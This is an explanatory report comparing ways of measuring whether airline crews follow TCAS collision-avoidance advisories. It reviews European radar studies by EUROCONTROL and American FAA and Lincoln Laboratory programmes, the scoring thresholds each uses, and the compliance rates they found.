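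Short advisories are hard to judge because TCAS can end an advisory after 5 seconds, when a crew that follows the standard model has only just begun to respond. Michalski and Drozdowski excluded advisories that lasted less than 8 seconds, and Londner and Moss required more than two downlinks, or about 10 seconds. These cutoffs are fair to the crews, but they also remove any case in which a pilot reacted wrongly to a brief advisory.

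When the analyst checks again later, more advisories have ended and drop out of the sample. In the European data, 57 of the 148 first Climb advisories and 34 of the 122 Descend advisories had ended by 12 seconds. Climb advisories that crews were following at 8 seconds dropped out at about the same rate as the others. For Descend, only 15% of the advisories being followed at 8 seconds dropped out, compared with about a third of those with a weak response or none. The share of compliant crews in the remaining Descend cases is therefore higher at 12 seconds than at 8, even if no crew changed what it was doing in between.

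### Flight-data recorders

Onboard recorders avoid most of these problems. They typically store altitude every second and vertical acceleration several times a second, on the same clock as the advisory. Airlines already download this data routinely to look for safety problems, a practice called flight-data monitoring.

IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) tells airlines how to use the data to check responses to TCAS. It recommends assessing every resolution advisory because they are rare. The analyst checks whether the crew filed a safety report and whether the response was quick and strong enough. A safety manager can then go through an animation of the flight with both pilots. If the crew did not file a report, their identity normally remains protected, and only a designated "gatekeeper" may contact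 them.

The guidance also recommends that airlines count their advisories by type, altitude, aircraft type and duration, and track the number per flight hour. For instance, an increase in Level Off advisories may mean that crews are approaching their assigned altitudes too fast.

The recorders can reveal errors that radar is likely to miss. During monitoring of TCAS version 7.0, analysts found pilots who first flew the wrong way and corrected themselves within seconds, which can happen between two radar sweeps. Recorders also show excessive g-forces and, on aircraft whose autopilot can fly an advisory, whether it was engaged. The radar studies count the aircraft's movement as the pilot's response, even though an autopilot may have flown some of the manoeuvres.

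An airline's data does not fully show what the other aircraft and the controller did. IATA and EUROCONTROL therefore advise airlines to work with the air traffic service that handled the flight, which has the radar recordings.

The main obstacle for outside researchers is getting access to airlines' data. Airlines collect it under confidentiality rules meant to keep the process non-punitive, and they rarely release it. IATA pools anonymous data from participating airlines in its Flight Data eXchange programme, which contained 2,434 TCAS resolution advisories from January 2017 to October 2021. The published figures show how often the advisories occurred and at what altitudes, but not how the crews responded. *Traffic Alert And Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (Drozdowski, 2021), however, supplements radar statistics with some data obtained directly from aircraft operators.

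### Method A: vertical speed at a fixed time

Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a chosen moment with a fixed range for each advisory, ignoring what the aircraft was doing when the advisory began. An advisory counts as followed if the vertical speed is between 300 feet per minute short of the green band on the pilot's instrument and 200 beyond it. For a Climb advisory, the green band covers 1,500 to 2,000 feet per minute, so the advisory counts as followed if the aircraft is climbing at just over 1,200 to 2,200 feet per minute.

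The table gives the thresholds, in feet per minute, from the IATA and EUROCONTROL guidance for TCAS version 7.1. Positive numbers are climbs and negative numbers are descents. For Descend, Increase Descent, downward Level Off and Maintain Vertical Speed in a descent, the same numbers apply with the signs reversed.

| Advisory | Followed | Not followed (too weak) | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
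| Climb, including crossing and reversed | 1,201 to 2,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Any descent | Above 2,200 |
| Increase Climb | 2,201 to 3,200 | 1,000 to 2,200 | Below 1,000 | Above 3,200 |
| Level Off, upward sense | −300 to 500 | −500 to −301 | Descent faster than 500 | Above 500 |
| Maintain Vertical Speed, climbing | 80% to 140% of required rate | 0 to 80% of required rate | Any descent | Above 140% of required rate |
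| Monitor Vertical Speed | Up to 300 beyond the limit | Does not apply | More than 300 beyond the limit | Does not apply |

Some of these labels can make a crew's response sound worse than it was. A crew that has received Increase Climb and is climbing at 900 feet per minute counts as "opposite", even though it is moving in the right direction. "Not followed" covers both crews that did nothing and crews that responded too weakly.

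Method A is easy to apply and does not require an estimate of the aircraft's starting vertical speed, which is useful when the start of the advisory is uncertain. Its main weakness is that a crew can respond exactly as TCAS assumes and still fail. At 8 seconds, a crew following the standard model has been accelerating for only 3 seconds and has changed its vertical speed by 1,448 feet per minute. This is enough to pass from level flight. But an aircraft that was descending faster than this when it received a Climb advisory is still descending at 8 seconds, so the response is classed as "opposite".

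Level Off advisories have the same problem. Michalski and Drozdowski examined why so many responses to downward Level Off advisories counted as opposite, and calculated an average vertical speed of more than 2,100 feet per minute when the advisory came. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute is still climbing at about 650 after 8 seconds of the standard response. That is above the 500 limit, so the response counts as opposite. They found that most of these cases were late level-offs rather than pilots moving the wrong way.

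Michalski and Drozdowski also applied the thresholds at 12 and 16 seconds. By 12 seconds, a pilot following the standard model can change vertical speed by 3,378 feet per minute, which is enough for a Climb response to pass if the aircraft was descending at less than about 2,180 feet per minute. The later checks are therefore fairer to crews that must make a large change, but they also give every other crew more time.

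### Method B: the speed the aircraft could have reached

EUROCONTROL developed Method B after experts who saw the results of Method A questioned whether that method was fair to a crew that was descending when it received a Climb advisory. Method B takes the vertical speed at the start of the advisory, allows the pilot 5 seconds to react, and then calculates what an acceleration of 0.25 g (482.61 feet per minute per second) could have achieved.

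For a Climb or upward Level Off advisory, the achievable vertical speed is

at 8 seconds: starting speed + (3 × 482.61) − 300

at 12 seconds: starting speed + (7 × 482.61) − 300

Subtracting 300 feet per minute allows for altitude steps, noise and tracker lag. The aircraft's target is either this achievable speed or a fixed limit, whichever is lower. The limit is the vertical speed the advisory requires minus the same tolerance, which gives 1,200 feet per minute for Climb and −300 for an upward Level Off, so a crew never has to exceed the required speed. The calculation is mirrored for Descend and downward Level Off.

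The analyst then places the response in one of five categories. For a Climb advisory they are:

| Category | Vertical speed at 8 or 12 seconds |
|---|---|
| Following | Above the target, up to 2,200 ft/min |
| Weak response | More than 300 ft/min above the starting speed, but not above the target |
| No response | Within 300 ft/min of the starting speed |
| Opposite | More than 300 ft/min below the starting speed |
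| Excessive | Above 2,200 ft/min |

Michalski and Drozdowski test for "following" and "weak response" first, and consider the other categories only if neither applies. A response to an upward Level Off is excessive if the aircraft climbs faster than 500 feet per minute.

The 2022 guidance gives a general version for any moment after the advisory. If V₀ is the starting speed, a the acceleration, t the time since the advisory and τ the allowed delay, the achievable speed before the tolerance is

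V₀ + a × (t − τ)

once t is greater than τ. This version can also score changed advisories, using the standard model's shorter delay and, for reversals and increases, its harder acceleration. Michalski and Drozdowski used Method B only for first advisories.

Method A judges whether a response is opposite mainly by which way the aircraft is moving, and Method B by which way its vertical speed has changed. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet per minute when it receives a Climb advisory, and 8 seconds later it is climbing at only 500. Method A classifies the response as too weak because the aircraft is still climbing, while Method B classifies it as opposite because the crew has reduced its rate of climb.

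Method B is the better test of whether a crew did what the TCAS logic assumes, but it needs more precision than the radar data can provide. Its tolerance of 300 feet per minute equals only 0.6 seconds of acceleration at 0.25 g, while the start of the advisory is uncertain by up to 4 seconds. A "weak response" also does not show whether the crew started late or pulled up too gently. For example, a climb of 1,000 feet per minute 8 seconds after the advisory, starting from level flight, could come from a pull-up at the full 0.25 g that began about a second late, or from one that began on time at about 0.17 g.

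The two methods' overall results also come from different samples. At 8 seconds, Method A covers 353 upward and 406 downward Level Off advisories. Method B's main results cover only 282 and 342, which match the numbers of advisories that lasted at least 16 seconds. This difference in samples may explain some of the difference between the methods' overall compliance rates. A separate breakdown by starting vertical speed applies Method B to all 759 Level Off advisories, so it is the better basis for comparison.

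### The American rule: 400 feet per minute within 15 seconds

Londner and Moss count a crew as complying with a first Climb or Descend advisory if the aircraft reaches at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, and as not complying otherwise. They note that earlier American work by Olson and Olszta used the same definition. The definition does not cover Level Off advisories.

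The rule suits coarse data because an error of a few seconds or a few hundred feet per minute will rarely change the result. It tests whether the crew eventually moved the right way, but hardly measures how quickly they responded. A crew in level flight could wait 14 seconds, pull up at 0.25 g and still reach 400 feet per minute in time.

The threshold is also little more than a quarter of the 1,500 feet per minute that the advisory requires. Most compliant crews probably exceeded the threshold by a wide margin. Londner and Moss found that peak vertical speed during the advisory averaged 1,622 feet per minute for compliant climbs and 1,308 for compliant descents.

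A bigger weakness of the American rule is that an aircraft can pass without any response from the crew. An aircraft already climbing at 500 feet per minute when it receives a Climb advisory meets the rule even if the pilot does nothing. Method A classifies the same inaction as "not followed", and Method B classifies it as "no response". Londner and Moss suspect that their definition accounts for part of the relationship they found between an aircraft's starting vertical speed and compliance.

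### One descent under three rules

The choice of rule can change the verdict on the crew. Suppose an airliner is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when it receives a Climb advisory, and 8 seconds later it is still descending, but at only 800 feet per minute.

Under Method A, this is an opposite response, because the aircraft is descending after an instruction to climb. Under Method B, the achievable speed is

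−2,000 + (3 × 482.61) − 300 = −852 feet per minute

A descent of 852 feet per minute is lower than the fixed limit of 1,200, so it becomes the target. The crew is descending at 800, slightly slower than the target, so it counts as "following". The American rule does not yet give a result, because the crew has another 7 seconds to reach a climb of 400 feet per minute.

The crew passes Method B by only 52 feet per minute. If the aircraft had been descending at 900 feet per minute, the response would have counted as weak. Radar data cannot reliably distinguish 800 from 900 feet per minute in a single case, because one 25-foot altitude step between European radar updates changes the calculated rate by 375 feet per minute.

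If the pilot keeps pulling up at 0.25 g, the aircraft's climb rate passes 400 feet per minute about 10.5 seconds after the advisory, which satisfies the American rule. At 12 seconds it is climbing at 1,130 feet per minute, which is above Method B's new target of 1,078 but below the 1,200 that Method A requires. If the pilot instead stops the descent and stays level, the crew fails all three tests.

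| Aircraft's vertical speed | Method A | Method B | American rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending at 800 ft/min after 8 s | Opposite | Following | Undecided |
| Climbing at 1,130 ft/min after 12 s, if the pull-up continues | Not followed (too weak) | Following | Complied |
| Level after 12 s, if the pilot stops the descent and stays level | Not followed (too weak) | Weak response | Did not comply |

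## How often European crews follow advisories

Michalski and Drozdowski used two methods to measure how often crews followed TCAS advisories in 12 months of radar data from western and central Europe. Eight seconds after an advisory, 38% of crews were following it according to Method A, and 55% according to Method B. By either method, a large share of crews did not respond as the TCAS logic assumes, and the share was much larger for Climb and Descend advisories than for Level Off.

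EUROCONTROL, which is responsible for identifying safety hazards across the European air traffic network, had listed crews not following advisories among its five main operational risks. Its *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* covered that risk in 2017. In a survey the same year, a significant number of pilots admitted that crews often do not follow advisories. Such a survey cannot measure how often this happens, so Michalski and Drozdowski used radar data.

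Michalski and Drozdowski scored 1,032 first advisories from more than nine million flight hours, after excluding 144 Monitor Vertical Speed advisories from their sample of 1,176. In 84% of the encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory. They do not name the months they studied, but the flights took place before they drafted their report in July 2020.

### Results after 8 seconds

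The first table gives the results by Method A.

| First advisory | Number | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 33 (22%) | 85 (57%) | 26 (18%) | 4 (3%) |
| Descend | 122 | 31 (25%) | 79 (65%) | 7 (6%) | 5 (4%) |
| Level Off, upward sense | 353 | 147 (42%) | 41 (12%) | 143 (41%) | 22 (6%) |
| Level Off, downward sense | 406 | 177 (44%) | 42 (10%) | 172 (42%) | 15 (4%) |
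| Maintain Vertical Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,032 | 391 (38%) | 247 (24%) | 348 (34%) | 46 (4%) |

Crews followed 24% of Climb and Descend advisories combined and 43% of Level Off advisories. The margins of error are about 5 percentage points for the first figure and about 3.5 for the second, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. The small difference between Climb and Descend could easily be due to chance.

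The failures also differ by advisory. Most crews who received Climb or Descend were moving in the right direction, but their vertical speed was too low. The usual failure for Level Off was an "opposite" response, which in most cases meant the aircraft was still levelling off.

The next table applies Method B to the same advisories, apart from the three Maintain Vertical Speed cases.

| First advisory | Number | Following | Weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
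|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 44 (30%) | 61 (41%) | 35 (24%) | 4 (3%) | 4 (3%) |
| Descend | 122 | 41 (34%) | 43 (35%) | 28 (23%) | 5 (4%) | 5 (4%) |
| Level Off, upward sense | 353 | 228 (65%) | 83 (24%) | 19 (5%) | 1 (under 1%) | 22 (6%) |
| Level Off, downward sense | 406 | 248 (61%) | 131 (32%) | 12 (3%) | 0 | 15 (4%) |
| All | 1,029 | 561 (55%) | 318 (31%) | 94 (9%) | 10 (1%) | 46 (4%) |

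These totals come from adding up the breakdown by starting vertical speed. Michalski and Drozdowski's summary of Method B covers only 894 advisories because it leaves out the 135 Level Off advisories that ended before 16 seconds. This hardly changes the percentages, as the summary also has 55% following, 31% weak, 9% with no response, 1% opposite and 4% excessive.

Leaving out the shorter advisories changes the result more for Level Off alone. Crews followed 51% of the 135 shorter Level Off advisories and 65% of the longer ones, so the summary gives 69% for upward Level Off advisories, compared with 65% in the full sample.

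Method B, the more lenient method, counts 173 more crews as following their advisories than Method A does. Of these crews, 152 had received Level Off, so the gap between the types of advisory is wider under Method B. By that method, crews followed 63% of Level Off advisories but only 31% of Climb and Descend advisories. The Climb and Descend rate stays at about a third or less even when crews are given more time, in the checks at 12 and 16 seconds.

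### Why Level Off scores better

Smaller manoeuvres for Level Off do not fully explain the difference. After 8 seconds, Method B requires the same change of vertical speed, 1,148 feet per minute, from a level aircraft that receives Climb and from an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute that receives Level Off.

A likelier explanation is that Level Off usually matches what the crew already intends to do. Of the 759 Level Off advisories, 736 went to aircraft that were climbing when they received a downward advisory or descending when they received an upward one. Many of these aircraft were probably approaching their assigned altitude, where the autopilot would have slowed the climb or descent anyway. Radar cannot distinguish this from a response to TCAS, so the Level Off rate may include some aircraft whose crews did nothing. Climb and Descend advisories more often take an aircraft away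 from its clearance, which the crew has to decide to do.

Under Method B, 23% of crews showed no visible response to Climb and Descend advisories, compared with 4% for Level Off, which fits this explanation. Some of these crews responded, but late. If a pilot begins a standard pull-up 7.4 seconds after the advisory, the vertical speed has changed by less than 300 feet per minute at the 8-second check, so Method B records no response.

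Crews follow some types of advisory much more often than others, so the overall rate depends heavily on which types TCAS issues. Level Off makes up almost three-quarters of the scored sample. If it had made up only half, and crews had responded to each type as they did, the Method B rate would have been 47% instead of 55%.

Most crews probably complied with the unscored Monitor Vertical Speed advisories, which require no manoeuvre. If all 144 crews did, the share of advisories followed would rise to 45% by Method A and 60% by Method B.

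### When TCAS changed the advisory

TCAS issued a second advisory lasting at least 8 seconds in 169 cases. Michalski and Drozdowski scored these only by Method A and found that crews followed 48% of them, which they call much better than the 38% for first advisories.

That comparison makes the crews' compliance look better than it was. Of the 169 second advisories, 138 were Level Off, which normally weakens an advisory that has already worked. Another 29 were instructions to climb or descend, in most cases because the first advisory was not enough. Crews followed 9 of these. Of the other responses, 14 were too weak, 4 were in the opposite direction and 2 were excessive.

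Method A is fairer to crews for changed advisories than for first advisories. The standard model gives crews 2.5 seconds to begin responding to a changed advisory, which leaves 5.5 seconds of acceleration before the 8-second check. At 0.25 g, that is enough to change vertical speed by about 2,650 feet per minute. The scoring is therefore less likely to explain the poor result, but that result rests on few cases. Only six of the 29 were reversals or "Increase" advisories, and crews followed three of them.

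### Aircraft that could not receive an advisory

Compliance rates leave out aircraft whose TCAS could not issue a resolution advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski looked for these aircraft in 14 days of the same recordings, using a status report that the transponder sends to the radar. They counted only conditions that lasted at least about 5 minutes on airline flights.

Of 122,068 flights, 1,715 (1.4%) had TCAS out of service, switched off or not installed. In most of Europe, an airline may fly an aircraft with a broken TCAS for up to 10 days, but in German airspace the limit is 3 days. Fourteen aircraft reported the fault on every day of the two weeks.

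Another 696 flights (0.6%) had TCAS set to give traffic advisories only. Crews sometimes choose this setting on parallel approaches to avoid unwanted advisories, so Michalski and Drozdowski excluded flight below 10,000 feet. They believe most of the remaining cases were mistakes with the selector switch. The error is easy to miss because the cockpit display still shows the surrounding traffic.

### The 2009 study of terminal areas

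EUROCONTROL's earlier study, *TCAS II performance in European TMAs* (2009), reported that pilots followed Climb and Descend advisories much more often. It covered three major terminal control areas, the blocks of airspace that protect arrivals and departures around large airports. The data came from three months of radar recordings in the winter of 2007 to 2008, with about 140,000 flight hours and 191 advisories.

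The analysts scored only Climb and Descend advisories, because they considered radar altitude too imprecise to judge a response to "Adjust vertical speed", the advisory that Level Off later replaced. Crews complied with 27 of the 46 advisories, or 59%. The report does not state what vertical speed a crew had to reach, or how quickly, for its response to count as compliance. For advisories that required no manoeuvre, the analysts saw no crew move into the forbidden range. This supports the assumption that most of the 144 unscored crews in the later study complied.

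The report also gives compliance as 38% for Climb advisories and 50% for Descend advisories, but these rates cannot combine to make 59% because both are lower. The figures would fit if they were the shares of advisories that crews did not follow. In that case, crews complied with about 62% of Climb advisories and half of Descend advisories.

Compliance did not necessarily fall from 59% in 2008 to 24% or 31% a decade later. The earlier rate is based on 46 cases, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 44% to 73%. The definition of compliance probably matters even more. Counting responses classed as weak under Method B as compliance raises the later study's rate for Climb and Descend from 31% to 70%. The earlier rate of 59% lies between the two, as expected if the analysts accepted some of these weak responses.

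The two studies also cover different kinds of flying. In the three terminal areas, TCAS issued an advisory about once every 730 flight hours, roughly ten times as often as in the later recordings. Two-thirds of the terminal-area advisories came below 5,000 feet, and 60% were triggered by aircraft without TCAS. Typically, an airliner or business jet on approach passed close to a light aircraft flying just below the terminal area.

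All 19 of the advisories that crews ignored or opposed were against such aircraft, below 3,500 feet. In 12 cases, the other aircraft was transmitting the general code for visual flight and was probably not under a controller's direction. Most of the crews who failed to comply were flying business jets for charter companies. EUROCONTROL suggests that pilots who often receive advisories near the bottom of a terminal area come to see them as a nuisance.

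The encounters were still dangerous, however, and about half of the 19 ended with less than 300 feet of vertical separation, the minimum that TCAS is designed to achieve at that height. In encounters below 3,500 feet, vertical separation averaged 330 feet when crews did not comply and 440 feet when they did.

In one encounter, a business jet that had just taken off from a secondary airport received a Climb advisory when another aircraft was half a nautical mile away, with 50 feet of vertical separation. The pilot stayed level, even after TCAS strengthened the advisory to Increase Climb. The two aircraft passed a quarter of a nautical mile apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically. Two minutes earlier, the jet's pilot had also not followed a Climb advisory against a third aircraft.

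In another case, a business jet received a Climb advisory when the other aircraft was 0.4 nautical miles away and their altitudes differed by 150 feet. The pilot began a slight descent instead, crossed the other aircraft's altitude and passed it with 60 feet of vertical separation. The radar data could not show why the pilot descended.

### EVAIR's reports and radar monitoring

EUROCONTROL also gathers information on advisories through EVAIR, its voluntary scheme for reporting air traffic incidents. *EVAIR Safety Bulletin No 9*, which covers 2008 to 2011, draws on about 10,000 reports from more than 200 airlines. It combines these with resolution advisories recorded automatically by 13 radar stations of two national air traffic services.

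Voluntary reports can include what the crew saw and thought, which radar cannot show. But they are a poor basis for a compliance rate, since a crew that disregarded an advisory has less reason to report it. The automatic recordings avoid this problem.

*Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, a press report on an earlier EUROCONTROL study, also describes data from 13 radars, probably from the same monitoring programme. The radars recorded an average of 120 incidents a month. Independent safety experts cited in the report blame pilots' complacency and overreliance on automation, but radar data alone cannot test either explanation.

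Michalski and Drozdowski cite a later EVAIR bulletin, covering 2010 to 2014, as evidence that pilots often do not follow advisories correctly. They say their own results agree with it, but the agreement is only that the problem exists. They do not compare EVAIR's definition of compliance or its rates with their own.

### How the industry received the study

EUROCONTROL published the first edition of Michalski and Drozdowski's report, which used only Method A, in October 2020. Its main result was already 38%, based on 1,184 advisories. A later check for duplicates and other errors reduced the sample to 1,176 but didn't change the percentage.

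The international associations of airline pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) accepted the finding. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice to their members, they said the trend "remains alarming". They told pilots always to follow an advisory and, if they decided against it, never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They also called for airlines to focus on incorrect responses in recurrent training.

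To prevent advisories, they also asked pilots to climb or descend no faster than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, unless a controller instructs otherwise. They advised controllers not to tell a crew to hold a particular vertical speed all the way to its assigned altitude, because the crew is then not allowed to reduce its rate of climb or descent.

IFALPA, IFATCA and the flight operators' organisation OPSGROUP all wrote that 34% of crews had manoeuvred in the opposite direction, but most of these aircraft were only slow to level off. Drozdowski and Michalski's *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* (2020), in EUROCONTROL's magazine *HindSight*, had itself described an opposite response to Level Off as an increase in vertical speed.

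The *HindSight* article ends with a note that EUROCONTROL had received several comments and was working on another way to assess responses. Michalski and Drozdowski added this as Method B in February 2021 to address experts' doubts about the fairness of Method A. They also added comparisons between types of aircraft and operator, and kept Method A. They suspect that Method A counts too many responses as opposite, but say that deciding which method is better may require data from the aircraft themselves.

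The two methods give quite different figures, and readers can choose between them. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a EUROCONTROL study to say that more than 40% of advisories are not followed correctly. That is close to the 45% of crews not following under Method B and well below the 62% under Method A. Airbus uses the figure to introduce two of its own products, one that helps prevent advisories and one that lets the autopilot fly them.

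The 2022 guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL, to which IFALPA contributed, lets airlines choose a method. IATA has since recommended that airlines use Method B to check their own flight data. It lists the removal of radar's timing error as one advantage, but using the aircraft's own recordings would remove that error from Method A too.

EUROCONTROL does not appear to have published a newer compliance rate. The aviation safety website SKYbrary last edited its summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, in March 2025, and it still gives the results from the 1,176 advisories. More recent national statistics tend to count advisories rather than measure how pilots respond. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation regulator FOCA, shows that reports of advisories in Switzerland have been more frequent since 2022, which could reflect more encounters,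 more diligent reporting or both.

Better evidence may come from the airlines' own recordings. IATA planned to add Method B results to its Flight Data eXchange programme in 2025 so that participating airlines could use them to improve their training.

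## How often American crews follow advisories

American researchers have measured crews' responses since 1991, a year after the first commercial TCAS units flew. Their estimates of how often crews follow Climb advisories range from 13% to 58%, mainly because some programmes defined compliance more strictly than others.

### Dallas/Fort Worth, 1991

When airlines began to fit TCAS, several airports reported more advisories than expected, some of which could contradict controllers' clearances. The FAA Technical Center adapted a radio test set to record the advisories, and engineers installed it in a maintenance building at Dallas/Fort Worth Airport. It ran unattended from 18 April to 18 June 1991 and picked up about 40,000 flights. Wapelhorst and Van Dongen (1992) report the results in *Test Results of Initial Installation of DATAS/TCAS Monitor*.

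Its antenna faced southeast and covered a wedge about 35 degrees wide and 30 miles long. Local controllers had suggested this direction because they remembered most advisories happening there. Arriving aircraft entered the area at 11,000 feet or higher, and departing aircraft left it at 10,000 feet or lower. An airliner flying level at 11,000 feet therefore often met one climbing fast towards 10,000. TCAS had no information that the climbing aircraft would level off, so it issued a climb advisory to the higher one.

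The monitor recorded an aircraft's altitude every 5 seconds, and every second during an advisory, which is more often than the later radar networks did. But it could not measure direction, and it usually did not identify the other aircraft.

Wapelhorst and Van Dongen scored 97 of the 119 encounters from plots of altitude against time. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Flight | Scored | Responded | Already complying | Ignored | Unsure |
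|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at Dallas/Fort Worth | 65 | 13 (20%) | 14 (22%) | 31 (48%) | 7 (11%) |
| Departing | 21 | 12 (57%) | 3 (14%) | 4 (19%) | 2 (10%) |
| Arriving at other airports | 11 | 0 | 2 (18%) | 8 (73%) | 1 (9%) |
| All | 97 | 25 (26%) | 19 (20%) | 43 (44%) | 10 (10%) |

The analysts counted any change of vertical speed in the right direction as a response, however small, and in some cases even if it came shortly after the advisory had ended. Departing crews responded most often by this measure, but many of them were due to level off at 10,000 feet anyway, and the analysts could not separate those level-offs from real responses.

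Most of the arriving crews who ignored an advisory were flying level and waiting to descend. The report's text gives 24 arrivals in which the crew ignored an advisory, 23 of them in level flight, but its percentages imply 31. The advisory usually weakened within seconds. The 11 aircraft approaching other airports were much lower, and their crews ignored advisories that became more urgent. One crew kept descending as TCAS first limited the descent to 2,000 feet per minute, then issued three stricter limits, and finally issued a Climb advisory.

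A second group at the Technical Center analysed the same recordings and concluded that crews had followed 12% of the advisories and ignored 55%, while the other 32% had no effect because the aircraft was already flying as the advisory required. This group counted an encounter as ignored if the crew disregarded the first of several advisories but complied later. Its percentages fit a sample of 105 encounters, so it may also have included a few that the first group left out. Among crews who needed to act and whose response was clear, the compliance rate was 37% by the first group's figures and 18% by the second's.

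The monitor could also detect when crews switched TCAS off. In 15 of the 97 encounters, the aircraft stopped reporting that it could issue resolution advisories, either during the advisory or afterwards. Ten did not report this capability again while in range. The other five stopped reporting it for only one 5-second scan, which could have been a fault or the crew briefly switching TCAS off. Nearly half of the 15 crews had also ignored the advisory. Wapelhorst and Van Dongen suspected that repeated alarms were annoying pilots, because some advisories changed after only a second or two and each change triggered another announcement.

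The Dallas/Fort Worth results come from an early version of TCAS at a spot chosen for its frequent advisories. Gallo and Tillotson (2012) note in the FAA briefing *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* that a 1993 software revision reduced nuisance alerts. The results are therefore a poor guide to how crews respond today, though they show how much the result can depend on who does the scoring.

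### Boston, 2005 to 2006

The next programme followed the July 2002 collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 over Überlingen, Germany. Both aircraft had working TCAS. The Russian crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while its TCAS was commanding a climb. The cargo crew followed its advisory to descend, and 71 people died. The FAA asked Lincoln Laboratory to find out whether similar encounters, in which one crew flies against its advisory and TCAS fails to reverse that advisory in time, were happening in the United States.

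The laboratory used a radar at Lexington, Massachusetts, which covered the airspace within 60 nautical miles. Between June 2005 and January 2006 it recorded 1,725 advisories in about 190 days of monitoring. Kuchar and Drumm give the crews' responses to the Climb advisories:

- 13% began to manoeuvre within 5 seconds and reached 1,500 feet per minute, as TCAS assumes.
- 63% manoeuvred in the right direction, but too slowly or too gently.
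- 24% manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

This is the strictest of the American tests, and some crews who started on time probably failed it. The analysts counted a response as starting when the vertical speed had changed by 400 feet per minute, which takes 0.8 seconds at the standard 0.25 g. A pilot who started to pull up after 4.5 seconds would therefore appear to have taken 5.3 seconds. The radar sweeps were also about 5 seconds apart, which adds to the uncertainty.

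TCAS issued one advisory for every 116 flight hours around Boston, about six times the rate EUROCONTROL found in three European terminal areas two years later. Kuchar and Drumm think visual separation is part of the reason. In clear weather, an American controller can make a crew responsible for staying clear of another aircraft that the crew can see, and the two aircraft may then pass close enough to trigger TCAS. Many of the Boston advisories came on the approaches to two parallel runways at Logan Airport, where controllers use this procedure. Small private aircraft also fly closer to other traffic in clear weather than is usual in Europe.

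Crews who can see the other aircraft may decide they don't need to follow the advisory, and Kuchar and Drumm accept that this can be reasonable. The 13% therefore reflects deliberate decisions as well as slow reactions, and the radar data cannot show how much each contributed.

### Five terminal areas, 2009

Olson and Olszta's study of more than 15,000 advisories from 2009 was the first large analysis of data from the FAA's national radar network. According to Londner and Moss, it found that crews complied with 41% of Climb advisories and 59% of Descend advisories, by the rule of 400 feet per minute within 15 seconds.

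Only about a third of American advisories are of these two types. Most of the rest are Monitor Vertical Speed, and the others were then "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", the predecessor of Level Off. The compliance rates therefore come from at most about 5,000 advisories.

American traffic rules explain much of this mix. Aircraft cruise at whole thousands of feet under instrument rules, and 500 feet above or below those altitudes under visual rules. TCAS can issue an advisory whenever it projects less than 600 feet between two aircraft, so it can issue one even when both are at their correct altitudes. Olszta and Olson examined 36,689 advisories from Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Southern California and Dallas, and found that 66% came from encounters between aircraft about 500 feet apart vertically. Another 7% came from aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart.

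In the routine encounters that Olszta and Olson could classify, about 80 to 85% of the advisories were the milder ones, Monitor Vertical Speed or Adjust Vertical Speed. The compliance rates for Climb and Descend therefore leave out most of the advisories that crews could satisfy by continuing as planned.

### What the FAA told pilots in 2012

By 2012 the network had recorded more than 135,000 advisories, and the FAA had started to present the results to pilots. Business jets had received 40% of the advisories, more than any other type of aircraft, because they often use smaller airports where private aircraft fly nearby. At some of these airports TCAS issued an advisory once every 20 flights, compared with once every 550 at the quietest airport in the sample.

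Dan Tillotson, who worked on the programme for the contractor ARINC, told the National Business Aviation Association that, overall, crews complied with "65 to 70 percent" of the advisories that required a manoeuvre (NBAA, 2012). The article does not give the rule used to judge compliance.

His range looks much better than the 2009 results, but the two may be consistent. Adjust Vertical Speed advisories also require a manoeuvre, usually one the crew was about to make. In Gallo and Tillotson's briefing, 37% of advisories were Climb or Descend, 22% were Adjust Vertical Speed and 41% were Monitor Vertical Speed. Leaving out Monitor Vertical Speed, if crews had followed every Adjust Vertical Speed advisory, they would have needed to follow only 44 to 52% of the Climb and Descend advisories to reach 65 to 70% overall. With the same mix, the 2009 rates for Climb and Descend give a combined rate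 of 47%.

The briefing, given to pilots at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, says crews in many cases do not respond to Climb and Descend advisories. At low altitude they respond less often to Climb and more often to Descend. Gallo and Tillotson think many crews who do not respond have seen the other aircraft, which FAA guidance accepts as a reason not to respond. Some airlines, however, allow their pilots to disregard an advisory only when following it would be unsafe.

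In 0.5% of the recorded encounters, the aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other with less than 300 feet of vertical separation. Most of these close encounters happened below 5,000 feet and involved a small piston-engined aircraft. In most of them, the crew's response to a Climb or Descend advisory fell short of the response TCAS is designed for.

In one such encounter, a business jet on final approach to an airport near Fort Worth received a Descend advisory because of a private aircraft flying under visual rules. The crew levelled off instead. The two aircraft passed less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 25 feet apart vertically. Gallo and Tillotson suggest that the crew had either not seen the other aircraft or was looking at the wrong one.

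Another of their cases would pass the American test for compliance, which covers only the first advisory. A controller's error had put a military cargo aircraft and other traffic at the same altitude. One crew climbed as TCAS commanded, which resolved the conflict, but it did not level off when the advisory weakened, and its aircraft came into conflict with a third.

### The rates from 2008 to 2016

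Londner and Moss used the largest sample, 80,955 encounters, to build a statistical model of pilots' responses. They give separate rates for encounters that did not involve approaches to parallel runways.

| Encounters | Climb | Descend | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 77% | 56% |
| Without parallel approaches | 58% | 69% | 62% |

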